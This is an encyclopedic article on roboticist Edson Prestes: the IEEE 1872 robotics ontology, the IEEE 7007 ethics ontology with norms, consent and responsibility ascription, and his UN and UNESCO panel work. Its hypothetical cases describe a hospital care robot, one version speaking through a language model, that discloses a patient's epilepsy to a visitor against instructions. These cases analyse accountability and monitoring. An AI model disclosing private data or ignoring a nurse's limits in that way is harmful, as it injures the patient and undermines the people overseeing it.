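# Edson Prestes on robotics ethics standards and global digital cooperation

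## Prestes's career and the first IEEE robot ontology

Edson Prestes (in full Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior) is a Brazilian roboticist and a full professor at the informatics institute of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. He was vice-chair of the working group that wrote IEEE 1872-2015, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that defines core terms of robotics in formal logic. He later chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7007-2021, which defines terms for ethical robots, and he sat on expert groups on digital cooperation and AI ethics at the UN and UNESCO.

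On his page at UFRGS, Prestes lists a computer science degree from the Federal University of Pará (1996), then a master's (1999) and a doctorate (2003) from UFRGS. He heads the university's Phi Robotics Research Group. Much of his earlier work concerns mobile robots. He and three colleagues from the University of São Paulo put together a book on the subject, *Robótica Móvel*, which won the Jabuti, Brazil's leading literary prize, in 2015. From 2014 to 2017 he co-organised a landmine-detection contest for autonomous ground robots at ICRA, a large IEEE robotics conference.

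### Standards, ontologies and axioms

A technical standard is a document of agreed definitions, requirements or methods. Following one is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The nearest political equivalent is soft law, which consists of rules or recommendations that guide conduct without being legally binding, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

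IEEE 1872-2015 is a technical standard that sets out an ontology, a formal list of the concepts in a field, with their definitions and relations, written for both people and software to use. The ontology relies on axioms, which are statements in formal logic that fix what a concept means and what follows from it.

*Towards a Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation* (Prestes, Carbonera and colleagues, 2013) began turning the field's vocabulary into logic, using as its reference the international standard ISO 8373, a glossary of robotics terms in ordinary prose. Unlike a prose glossary, an ontology written in logic lets a program infer new facts and detect contradictions. For example, a small ontology might hold that every robot is a device and that every device is a physical object that someone made. If someone enters a self-driving warehouse cart as a robot, a program can infer that the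 cart was made by someone, though nobody entered that fact. If the cart is also entered as a purely abstract thing, and the ontology includes an axiom that nothing is both physical and abstract, the program can report a contradiction.

### Inside IEEE 1872-2015

They faced the problem that roboticists use their most basic words in different senses. Definitions of "robot" vary widely among writers, and "position" can mean a pair of coordinates or a relative description such as "in front of the box". People can clear up these differences in conversation, but two machines exchanging data cannot.

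IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society started a study group on the problem in early 2011 and made it an official working group that November. According to *Standard Knowledge for Robots*, a 2015 release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the group came to include 166 experts from 23 nations. Craig Schlenoff, a NIST engineer, chaired the group. One of the society's meeting notices, *RAS Standards Working Group*, lists both Schlenoff and Prestes under "Chairs", but Prestes gives his position as vice-chair.

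The group built its ontology in layers. The top layer is SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which an earlier IEEE group had developed. It is an upper ontology, meaning that its concepts are general enough for any subject. SUMO divides everything into physical entities, which exist in space and time, and abstract entities, which do not. Physical entities are either objects, which keep their identity as they change, or processes, which unfold in stages. CORA, the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation, is below SUMO, and each of its concepts is a special case of one in SUMO.

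Three smaller ontologies complete the set. CORAX covers notions that SUMO lacks but that are too general for CORA, such as design, physical environment and interaction. RPARTS deals with robot parts, and POS with position and orientation. CORAX and POS exist largely because the group compared SUMO and CORA with an existing ontology for kitting (gathering the parts for an assembly job) and found important concepts missing, as Fiorini, Carbonera and colleagues (2014) recount in *Extensions to the core ontology for robotics and automation*. Prestes co-authored that paper. It predates the final vote on the standard, so the published axioms may differ from it in detail.

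In CORA, a robot is a device that is also an agent. It is a manufactured physical thing, made of parts, that acts to accomplish a task, whether on its own or under someone else's control. The group deliberately gave only necessary conditions, which must be true of any robot, and no sufficient ones. A program can therefore infer from "x is a robot" that x is a device and an agent, but it cannot infer that x is a robot from any description of x, however complete. A chatbot is excluded because it is not a physical device, while whether a dishwasher is a robot is a matter of opinion. Fiorini and colleagues accepted that some things would count as robots that some roboticists would exclude, in order to leave out almost nothing that the field calls a robot.

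A robot group, such as a robot football team, is a set of robots organised around a common goal, and the group itself counts as an agent. A robotic system combines robots with other devices that help them operate. The working group's example is a car assembly cell, where the machinery that moves the car body is part of the system although it is not a robot.

CORA defines five modes of robot autonomy, four adapted from ALFUS, an earlier framework for unmanned vehicles. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot solves a task without human intervention and adapts to conditions. In the semi-autonomous mode, the robot and a human operator plan and carry out the task together. The operator of a teleoperated robot either drives its actuators using sensor feedback or repeatedly gives it incremental goals. The operator of a remote-controlled robot relies only on watching it directly, and the robot takes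 no initiative. The working group added the fifth mode, automated, for machines such as mechanical dolls that need little human attention but only follow a script.

In CORA, each of these modes is a relation between a robot and a process, not a type of robot, just as being a student is a relation between a person and a school. A cleaning robot might be fully autonomous in finding dirt and only semi-autonomous in planning its route, so describing a robot as autonomous is incomplete unless the description names the task.

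The ontology treats robot parts similarly. A battery is still a battery outside a robot, so "robot part" is a role that a device plays while it is connected to one. An earlier draft expressed this with a separate class for each kind of part, such as "wheel as robot part". The group dropped that scheme because the resulting models became too complicated to manage and might have discouraged people from adopting the ontology.

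### Two robots and a coffee cup

Gonçalves, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, in *IEEE Standard for Autonomous Robotics Ontology*, use a coffee-making task to show what the position axioms are for. A two-armed robot on a table has to prepare a cup of coffee, but the cup is on a shelf out of its reach. A mobile robot fetches the cup and sets it down within reach of the arms. Suppose that different companies made the two robots, and that the mobile robot finds a spot for the cup and reports the spot's position as (0.5, 0) in metres. The arm robot cannot use these coordinates without knowing what point they are measured from.

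The rules come from a 2013 conference paper by Carbonera, Fiorini and colleagues, in *Defining Positioning in a Core Ontology for Robotics*, with Prestes as third author. Two axioms matter first:

$$\forall p\;\; \mathrm{PPoint}(p) \rightarrow \exists!\,c\;\; \mathrm{CS}(c) \wedge \mathrm{in}(p,c)$$

$$\forall c\;\; \mathrm{CS}(c) \rightarrow \exists!\,o\;\; \mathrm{Object}(o) \wedge \mathrm{ref}(c,o)$$

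Every position point lies in exactly one coordinate system, and every coordinate system has exactly one reference object. So (0.5, 0) becomes a position only when the report identifies its coordinate system and, through that system, the reference object, which in this case is the mobile robot itself.

The arm robot now needs the same point in its own coordinate system. Another axiom allows an object to have positions in two coordinate systems only if there is a transformation from each to the other. (The printed formula doesn't require the two points to be different, so read literally it would put a single point in two systems at once. The drafters plainly meant two different points.) If both systems descend from a common one, such as the room's, the robots can chain two transformations, from the mobile robot's system to the room's and then from the room's to the arm's.

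In an example with invented numbers, the mobile robot stands at (2, 1) in the room, rotated a quarter-turn to the left. The cup is half a metre ahead of it, at (0.5, 0) in the robot's own coordinates and (2, 1.5) in the room's. The arm robot's coordinate system has its origin at (2, 2) and no rotation, so the cup is at (0, −0.5) for the arm. If the arm had treated (0.5, 0) as its own coordinates, it would have reached for (2.5, 2) in the room and closed its gripper about 70 centimetres from the cup.

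The ontology requires that a transformation exist but does not supply it. The mobile robot still has to work out its own position, and if it is wrong by ten centimetres, its report will be too. The axioms contain no term for measurement error. They also describe a single instant, as Carbonera and colleagues point out, so a cup's position that was correct when recorded violates no axiom after someone moves the cup.

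The ontology defines phrases such as "left of the box" even more loosely. It treats the phrase as a region that a mathematical operator generates from the box, but leaves the choice of operator open. One maker might use a narrow cone and another everything on that side of the room, and both would comply. The ontology provides a place to record which operator each robot uses, but the two companies still have to agree on one.

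The 2015 ontology also does not define what "fetch the cup" is. Fiorini and colleagues left tasks, planning, control and change over time to future work. The NIST release is therefore rather optimistic when it describes a manufacturing robot that could use such a knowledge base to identify which tasks it can do and judge whether to accept a new order. Later, the release more cautiously calls the standard "a starting point".

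### Recognition, revision and use

IEEE approved the standard on 16 February 2015 and published it on 10 April (IEEE, 2015). It was the Robotics and Automation Society's first standard. In December the IEEE Standards Association gave its Emerging Technology Award to the working group as a whole, and Prestes received a plaque and a certificate for his service as vice-chair.

The following year, the US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* named the standard as an example of one relevant to AI. The plan came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research in networking and information technology. Prestes quotes the passage on his page. The passage recognises the standard but does little to assess it. It describes a common set of terms and definitions that allows "unambiguous knowledge transfer" among humans, robots and other artificial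 systems, which closely follows the working group's own statement of its goal. The plan reports no test or deployment.

The ontologies' developers did not intend them to be used unchanged. *Requirements for Building an Ontology for Autonomous Robots*, a later paper by Bayat, Bermejo-Alonso, Prestes and colleagues, describes them as "too broad to be used directly in any system implementation" and says that specialists are expected to extend them. In that paper, compliance means that an extension's axioms must be consistent with those of the standard.

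IEEE has published two extensions. The first, IEEE 1872.2-2021, covers autonomous robots. IEEE (2022) approved it in September 2021 and published it the following May. Its drafters aligned it with DOLCE, a second upper ontology, as well as with SUMO, because research teams were already using both. It also separates a robot's function from its behaviour, so that an engineer can compare what the robot is supposed to do with what it does. The second, IEEE 1872.1-2024, adds the account of tasks that the original standard lacked. IEEE (2024) published it in June 2024, nine years after the original, and a guide to implementing it is in preparation.

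A third extension, on reasoning about several robots at once, has moved slowly. In 2022 the plan for IEEE's *Standard for Ontology Reasoning on Multiple Robots* included cloud robotics, trust and security. When IEEE authorised the project again in June 2026, the scope no longer included any of these topics.

On 26 March 2026 IEEE moved the original standard, 1872-2015, to "inactive-reserved", the status for standards that have gone ten years without a revision. The change is administrative and does not reflect a judgment of the content. IEEE had authorised a revision in September 2025 under a new working group chair, William Harrison, and that work continues. The 2021 extension, which builds on the original, is still active.

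The evidence that these standards are used comes from research groups. The fullest outside assessment is by Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Fay (2022), in *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots*. Working in Hamburg, they wanted a common way to describe what robots from different makers can do, which is very close to the problem that the IEEE group set out to solve. They found that ROSETTA, a project on industrial robots, had built its ontology on CORA, and they judged the 2015 standard a suitable foundation that needs extending. They considered the 2021 extension promising but too abstract to apply in practice, and they objected that the ontology itself was not publicly available. hsu-aut's *IndustrialStandard-ODP-IEEE1872-2* partly addresses that last problem with a free version that developers can import into their own ontologies.

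Other evidence of the ontology's influence is weaker. *Can I do it* (2024) reports that recent studies extended CORA to structure how a robot carries out a task. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) lists the 2021 extension among its references, which shows only that researchers still read it. Hardware makers would be the most important users for robots like the two in the coffee example. *An information model for modular robots* (2018) mentions open-source implementations of the IEEE ontology but proposes a separate, simpler model for these manufacturers.

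## How IEEE 7007 describes ethical robots

IEEE 7007-2021 adds terms for consent, rules and blame, which IEEE 1872-2015 lacks. With the earlier standard, a program can infer that a hospital's care robot is a device and an agent, but without those terms it cannot record that the robot told a visitor something private about a patient.

The newer standard came out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. IEEE set up the initiative in 2016 so that everyone who designs or manages such systems would learn to prioritize ethical considerations. Its principles appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). Prestes sat on the initiative's Affective Committee (affective computing deals with machines that detect or imitate emotion). *RobotEthics*, a page from his research group, raises a concern about companion robots, because young children need human contact to develop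 and a lack of it may bring on dementia sooner in the elderly.

An engineer cannot program a principle such as "respect privacy" without deciding what counts as private data and consent. The initiative therefore also started a series of standards projects, with fifteen working groups by 2021. IEEE authorised the 7007 project on 18 May 2017, approved the finished standard on 23 September 2021 and published it on 12 November (IEEE, 2021). Anyone can download it free. Prestes's working group included lawyers as well as engineers. Michael Houghtaling, a technical editor, was a retired IBM software engineer. Nicola Fabiano had headed San Marino's data protection authority, and Ozlem Ulgen studies the law of AI and robotics at the University of Nottingham.

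The group devised its own working method, ROSADev, which *Robotic standard development life cycle in action* (Olszewska, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2019) describes as "middle-out". Drafters begin with moderately general concepts, such as norm and plan, then work up to broader ones and down to particular applications, revising as they go. In 2021 the IEEE Standards Association gave the group its Emerging Technology Award for "an innovative ontological standard on the ethics of artificial intelligence" (award citation in IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!*).

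### A care robot and a visitor

Suppose a care robot brings tablets to a hospital patient, Ms Lima. When a visitor asks what they are for, the robot looks up her record and, without her consent, tells him that she has epilepsy. IEEE 7007 has a term for nearly every part of this case.

IEEE 7007-2021 has a small top-level ontology and four others that each cover one subject. The top-level ontology supplies only the general categories that the other four need. Like SUMO, the upper ontology behind the 2015 standard, it separates physical things from abstract ones. The robot, the visitor and Ms Lima's file are physical and persist through time. The disclosure is an event within a longer process, the visit. The hospital's confidentiality rule is abstract because it is a description of how to act.

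The working group wrote its definitions in the Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a way of typing formal logic as plain text. Each statement stands in brackets, with the operator first and whatever it applies to after it. For example, the standard classes every norm violation as an action event. In simplified form, an axiom to that effect looks like this:

`(forall (x) (if (NormViolation x) (ActionEvent x)))`

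In words, every norm violation is an action event. Many developers work instead in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which has more software support but can express less. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group translated the axioms into OWL, but some of them have no exact equivalent there. A developer who uses only the OWL version therefore loses some of the checks.

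In this ontology, an ethical theory prescribes norms, or rules and laws about how agents should act. An agent perceives a situation and selects a plan from a repertoire that the theory constrains. The plan's actions either satisfy the norms or fail to. Ms Lima's hospital might adopt a theory of medical duty with the norm "do not reveal health data without the patient's consent". The robot might have three plans for responding to a visitor's question: answer it, refer the visitor to a nurse, or ask the patient. A designer can use these terms to list the norms that apply to each plan and find the plans that nobody has checked.

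The ontology also has terms for roles, reasons and conflicts. An agent in the role of caregiver has a duty to protect the person who depends on it. An "action rationale" records why an agent did something. If a robot accepts a patient's refusal to take a medicine, for example, the rationale might be respect for her autonomy. An "ethical dilemma" is a case in which norms conflict or no choice is clearly acceptable. If Ms Lima were having a seizure and the visitor were the only other person in the room, the robot's duty to get her help might conflict with its duty of confidentiality.

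Houghtaling and colleagues show how a program can enforce a norm. Their robot advises flood response teams, and one of its norms forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. They wrote this norm as a rule. If an area is unsafe, it is the destination of an evacuation, and the norm applies to that action, the program marks the norm as activated and the action as disabled. The designer of the care robot could write a similar rule to disable "answer the question" when the listener has no right to the answer.

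The care robot's rule is harder to write than the one in the flood example, where someone has already marked the area as unsafe. It depends on the absence of Ms Lima's consent, and neither CLIF nor OWL lets a program conclude that a statement is false just because nobody has entered it. If the database contains nothing about this visitor, the rule never takes effect. The designer has to mark him explicitly as unauthorised, or add a step, outside the logic, that treats everyone without recorded consent as unauthorised.

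**Data privacy and protection.** The ontology defines personal data as any information artefact about a person, with health data as a subtype. A "controller", such as the hospital, manages access to the data under an access policy that implements a general principle such as privacy by design. Consent is a relation among three things rather than a yes-or-no property of the patient. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a man who consents to share his medical record with a hospital as part of his admission. Ms Lima may have done the same, and a designer who records her consent in this form can see that it does not cover a conversation with her visitor.

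The group drew on existing law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but kept the concepts general because laws differ between places and change quickly. So the hospital still has to find out what local law requires.

**Transparency and accountability.** A nurse now asks the robot why it told the visitor about the epilepsy. In this ontology she is the "audience" and her question expresses a "transparency concern". The robot selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. It can draw on data about itself, such as the log of its conversation with the visitor, and on data about its surroundings, such as the ward's visitor list. Provenance data shows where each item came from, so the nurse can judge how far to trust it. If the visitor asked the same question, he or she should get a different explanation, because a full one would reveal even more of Ms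 Lima's record. The ontology allows for this by tying each explanation to its audience, but the designer has to write the separate plans.

**Ethical violation management.** Here the disclosure counts as a norm violation. An "ethical behaviour monitor", which may be a component of the robot, another robot or a person, detects it and creates an incident record. The violation then triggers a "responsibility ascription", a social process in which an authority, such as a hospital ethics board, decides which agents are responsible.

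The board has to justify its decision in a document made up of "grounds for ascription". Some grounds concern causation, meaning who acted, what they did and what resulted. Others concern the people and organisations involved, including what they knew, what they could do and what their roles required. Suppose the log shows that the manufacturer shipped the robot with a default setting that let it answer any question from anyone in the room, and that the hospital never changed the setting. The board could hold both responsible, citing the log, the setting and the hospital's duty as controller. If it finds that they also broke the law, the ascription may carry a liability sanction.

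A designer can use this part of the ontology before any incident happens. The robot has to log which plan it selected, and the hospital has to record who set the robot's defaults, if a board will need that information.

### Who can be responsible

The board could not hold the robot solely responsible. Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, set out the rule:

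- An autonomous system acting alone bears no responsibility for breaking any norm, ethical or legal.
- No autonomous system bears responsibility for breaking a legal norm, even as part of a team.
- A system can share responsibility only as a member of a team that humans direct, and only if its own action caused the violation.

The axioms also limit shared responsibility to a specific set of ethical norms. Apart from that limit, the rule comes to this (the notation is a paraphrase):

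$$\mathrm{Resp}(s,v) \rightarrow \mathrm{Ethical}(v) \wedge \mathrm{HumanTeam}(s) \wedge \mathrm{Caused}(s,v)$$

A system bears responsibility for a violation only if the violation breaches an ethical norm, the system belongs to a human-directed team, and the system caused the violation. Meeting all three conditions does not by itself make a system responsible.

The robot's answer to the visitor may break both a data protection law and the hospital's own ethical norm. The board would then need to assign legal and ethical responsibility separately. It could hold the hospital or the manufacturer legally responsible, but never the robot. If the robot was working under a nurse's direction, the board could hold it ethically responsible, but only alongside the humans in the chain.

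Houghtaling and colleagues defend the rule on legal and moral grounds. An autonomous system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or punish it. A company has legal personality, but only because humans act for it. Morally, the system cannot tell right from wrong, and sanctions would have no effect on it. They add that humans design, develop and deploy these systems, so existing people and companies can answer for any harm.

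That last claim is harder to defend if the robot speaks through a language model. Suppose the manufacturer tested the model thoroughly, the hospital checked the tests, and the nurse on the night shift told the robot to give out only visiting hours. A visitor asks when Ms Lima will be home, and the robot replies that her doctors first want to bring her seizures under control. The model had given no answer like this in any of the tests.

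If the robot was acting alone, the rule excludes it, and the board has to look for a responsible human. The law may still hold the hospital liable as controller, since some laws impose liability without fault. Ethical responsibility is harder to ascribe because its grounds include knowledge and capability, and nobody here knew of the danger or neglected a reasonable check. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Humans were involved in making the robot, so there are people to consider, but their involvement doesn't show that any of them deserves blame. The board could argue that the hospital took on the risk when it let a language model speak to visitors, but that is a substantive moral view that the standard does not supply.

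Suppose instead that the board treats the robot and the nurse as a team. The robot can now share ethical responsibility, although it has no more moral understanding than when it acted alone. The argument that it cannot tell right from wrong should exclude it here too. Perhaps the group meant shared responsibility to record the robot's part in what happened, but the ontology already has event causation for that. The rule at least prevents people from putting all the blame on a machine, though they can still put some of it there.

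Much also depends on whether the nurse was directing the robot or just on duty down the corridor. Deciding this takes a judgment about how the ward works, which a hospital would do well to make before an incident.

### Norms, plans and voluntary use

IEEE 7007-2021 does not choose between ethical theories. Two hospitals could both use it correctly even if one forbids any disclosure without consent and the other lets robots talk freely to close relatives. Houghtaling and colleagues accept this, arguing that the field is too young, and its norms too likely to change, for a standard to settle them. That is a fair defence of a shared vocabulary, which would at least let the two hospitals state exactly where they differ. It fits less well with their suggestion that a system built on the ontologies could determine how to address an ethical dilemma, because the ontologies let a program represent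 a dilemma but somebody still has to supply a method for resolving it.

The concepts also fit most easily when a robot has explicit plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), for example, uses a planning model made up of facts that are true or false, actions with preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. The paper expresses several ethical principles in the same formal terms, so a program can test a plan against each of them. For the care robot, the action "answer the question" would have the effect "the visitor knows the diagnosis". A program could find that effect in the plan and reject the plan before the robot spoke.

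A language model that composes its reply word by word need not contain any such list of actions and effects. Houghtaling and colleagues count even a simple industrial robot that stops when it detects movement as selecting plans under an ethical constraint, because its designers coded the constraint into it. An engineer could describe a learned model in the same way, but the plan would then be the engineer's interpretation of the model's behaviour, and an explanation based on it might not give the real cause of the answer. The part of the standard that deals with violations is easier to apply to such a model, because a separate monitor can compare what the robot said with Ms Lima's consent record without knowing how the model produced the words.

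Like other technical standards, IEEE 7007-2021 is voluntary, and it would be hard to test a robot against it. In *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, Winfield and Studley (2023) sort standards into specifications, test methods, practices, guidelines and definitions, and note that an inspector can typically check a product only against the first three. IEEE 7007-2021 is mostly definitions, so a manufacturer could use all its terms correctly and still sell a robot that reveals people's diagnoses.

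The purpose clause of IEEE's *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021) states that conforming to the standard does not mean complying with any law, and that users have to find the applicable ethical criteria themselves. Houghtaling and colleagues hope that certifiers will combine the ontologies with IEEE's ethical certification programme, but acknowledge that certification would also require checks on safety and security that the vocabulary does not cover.

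Regulation also depends on where the robot works. Winfield and Studley argue that in Britain, care robots in hospitals and care homes probably come under the workplace safety regulator, because those places are workplaces. The same robot in Ms Lima's house would have had no regulatory oversight.

Two papers from 2026 make related criticisms. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* rates the IEEE 7000 series, which includes IEEE 7007-2021, as voluntary and centred on developers, with only partial coverage of deployment and monitoring. IEEE 7007-2021 is indeed voluntary. The criticism about deployment and monitoring applies less to it, since monitors and incident records are among its central concepts, though it does not require anyone to install a monitor.

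*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that international safety standards for robots cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority. The care robot could meet all these standards and still tell the visitor about the epilepsy. *ARC* also cites a study of 20 recent European research projects on robots for elderly care, which found that the projects paid limited attention to ethics and law and often treated the robots as outside products with no place in accountability structures. Such projects seem the most likely to need the vocabulary of IEEE 7007-2021.

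### Expected and documented uses

When the working group won its award, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society listed five uses for the standard: teaching ethical design, training officials and institutions, building its terms into robots, providing definitions for public policy, and strengthening cooperation between states. Houghtaling and colleagues later developed the last idea into a framework for countries to store data in a common format and learn from one another's cases. A hospital in Porto Alegre could then compare its incident with similar ones in Lisbon. These uses were hopes, and the flood robot was only a worked example. In 2023 the group still expected future applications to provide better validation.

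*Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, Santos dos Reis and colleagues, December 2025) describes one application of the standard, a system for the enclosed work areas where factory robots operate. Factories suit the approach because engineers there already write down tasks and safety rules. Prestes co-wrote the paper, so it is evidence that people close to the standard can build on it, but not that outsiders have adopted it.

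Prestes and Houghtaling (2025), in *Beyond Industry*, report that people have promoted and cited the standard well outside the usual settings for technical standards. In their subtitle, they claim an influence on geopolitics. Citations alone are weak evidence of that, since an official can cite a standard without changing any policy because of it. Academic interest has been modest. The 2021 article by Prestes and colleagues has 14 citations in Scopus, and the fuller account by Houghtaling and colleagues has 25 in SciVal.

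IEEE has authorised the working group to write an extension, P7007.1, for classifying the risks of AI systems before, during and after deployment. Unlike the 2021 standard, it will also cover software that does not control a robot, such as a hospital chatbot that gave the visitor the same answer.

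## His part in the UN, UNESCO and military AI expert groups

While Prestes was leading the work on IEEE 7007-2021, he sat on expert groups at the UN and UNESCO, and in 2024 he joined another on military AI. All three groups drafted principles and recommendations for governments and companies. None of these texts is legally binding, and Prestes had a different amount of say in each.

### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

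António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Panel in July 2018. Its terms of reference (EuroDIG, *Terms of Reference of the Panel*) gave 20 members nine months to identify gaps in how governments, companies, engineers and civil society cooperate on digital technology, and to recommend remedies. Members served in a personal capacity, and donors paid for the work. The terms also required the Panel to respect existing UN structures and the "prerogatives" of industry, which left little room for radical proposals.

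The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired the United Nations' High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its members included three serving ministers, the economist Jean Tirole, the Kenyan digital equality campaigner Nanjira Sambuli, and Vinton Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols. Prestes and Isabel Guerrero, a Chilean former World Bank vice-president, were the two Latin American members.

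Prestes describes the deliberations of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in his introduction to *A era da interdependência digital* (2020), the Brazilian edition of the panel's report. The members first met by video in August 2018, then in person in New York, Geneva and Helsinki. Between meetings, they and their secretariat held or attended 125 events, received 167 written submissions and heard from more than 4,000 people in 104 countries. At the first meeting, Prestes argued for a focus on AI and ethics. In New York he gave the presentation on human rights and human agency, citing cases of AI systems that had violated rights. In December he spent three days visiting companies and officials in Israel.

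Members often disagreed, which Prestes attributes to their different cultures and worldviews. He gives the example of digital IDs, which people in Scandinavia use for their own benefit but other governments have reportedly used to persecute minorities and political opponents. A recommendation for or against digital IDs would therefore have been wrong for some countries.

Prestes repeatedly proposed a new Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the digital world, until colleagues persuaded him that starting the process might open a "Pandora's box". He doesn't explain the danger, but presumably some governments would have used a new negotiation to weaken rights they had already accepted. The members settled on the milder recommendation 3A, which urges the Secretary-General to review how existing human rights agreements apply to new technologies.

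The Panel approved its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 15 May 2019 and published it on 10 June. Earlier drafts had contained more recommendations and more technical language. The final version has eleven recommendations in five groups, which Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reproduces in full:

- On the digital economy, the Panel wanted every adult to have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, along with digital financial and health services. It also proposed a platform for sharing digital public goods (such as open software and data), policies to include women and marginalised groups, and common measures of inclusion.
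- To build skills and institutions, it proposed regional and global "help desks" where governments, companies and civil society could get advice.
- On human rights, it made three recommendations: the review in 3A, a call for social media companies to respond to concerns about rights violations, and a set of principles for autonomous systems.
- On security, it proposed a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security.
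- On cooperation itself, it asked the Secretary-General to consult on new mechanisms, with the aim of a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

Recommendation 3C sets out the principles for autonomous systems. Designers should make it possible to explain a system's decisions, and humans should be accountable for its use. Audits and certification schemes should check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, and "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."

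Prestes was chairing a group that was writing such an ethical standard, but he doesn't claim credit for the wording of 3C. He recalls that the Panel discussed life-and-death decisions by computers, with lethal autonomous weapons as an example, and reached consensus after many rounds of negotiation.

The Panel's sentence about life and death clearly applies to a drone that picks its own human targets. It is less clear whether it applies to a car that brakes by itself or to hospital software that ranks patients for intensive care, though both affect who lives. Banning automatic braking would probably cause deaths. The Panel left such cases to later discussion of how its principles would apply "in different social settings".

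The Panel described three models for cooperation in general and did not choose between them. "IGF Plus" would strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that can discuss policy but not decide it. A "distributed co-governance architecture" would copy the bodies that maintain the internet's technical rules. Voluntary networks of experts would draft norms that governments could adopt. Under the "digital commons architecture", states and others would manage parts of the digital world as shared resources, much as they do with the high seas or outer space.

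The Panel's membership is open to objection because people from large technology companies helped write recommendations about their own industry. Ma chaired Alibaba, Cerf was a vice-president of Google, and Kira Radinsky was director of data science at eBay. The governments of Norway and the United Arab Emirates also each gave money to the Panel and had a minister on it. The formal reply is that all members served in a personal capacity. The Panel also argued that cooperation between governments has to be complemented by cooperation with companies, researchers and civil society, particularly from developing countries. That is a reason to include Google's expertise, but members still have interests when they serve in a personal capacity.

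The recommendation on social media shows how mild the Panel's recommendations could be. It calls on companies to work with governments, civil society and human rights experts to "fully understand and respond to" concerns, but sets no deadline or penalty. There is no evidence in the record that the company members caused this mildness, and a panel with no power to impose penalties might have written much the same thing without them. According to the report, not every member agreed with every recommendation, although the Panel endorsed the whole.

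### From the Panel's report to the UN's AI bodies

More than 100 governments and organisations responded to the report. The UN sorted them into eight discussion groups, one of them on AI and recommendation 3C, and Guterres used the groups' advice in his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of 11 June 2020. In it, he reviewed each of the Panel's recommendations and proposed action. On AI, he promised to support cooperation that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace".

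The Panel wanted a global commitment in 2020, but UN member states did not adopt one until September 2024, when they approved the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. The compact is non-binding and covers connectivity, data, online safety and AI. The Panel had also suggested that Guterres might appoint a technology envoy. In 2022 he gave that post to Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who had co-led the Panel's secretariat.

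In the Compact, states agreed to create two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The link back to 2019 is weaker here, because none of the Panel's eleven recommendations was for a scientific panel. The two bodies follow more closely from the work of the UN's later advisory body on AI, which proposed both in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Prestes doesn't list the advisory body among his memberships.

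Both institutions are now running. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who, like Prestes and his colleagues in 2018, serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel warned in its preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report came out shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

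Governments disagree about how large the UN's role should be. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI for non-military purposes. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the draft includes a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. The Panel had hoped that states would unite around shared values such as human rights, but this draft divided them even though it affirms those rights.

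### The UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2019 UNESCO's member states decided to draw up a global text on the ethics of AI. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed 24 experts to write the first draft and on 11 March 2020 invited Prestes to join them. UNESCO then consulted governments, companies, researchers and the public on the draft, nationally and regionally. Government negotiators revised the text in 2021, and the member states adopted it on 23 November. On his page at UFRGS, Prestes writes that he is "deeply proud" to have helped craft it. His contribution was to the experts' draft, and neither he nor UNESCO has attributed particular passages to him.

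UNESCO's text on the ethics of AI is a recommendation. Governments that adopted it in 2021 made a political commitment, but nobody can take them to court for breaking it. UNESCO can also adopt conventions, which legally bind the states that ratify them. IEEE RAS's notice of Prestes's appointment, *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, incorrectly described the planned AI text as an "international law". The notice's example of an earlier UNESCO text of this kind, the 1997 declaration on the human genome, is not a treaty either.

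The Recommendation rests on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, make these more specific. Most of the text then turns to what governments should do in eleven policy areas:

- impact assessment, governance and data
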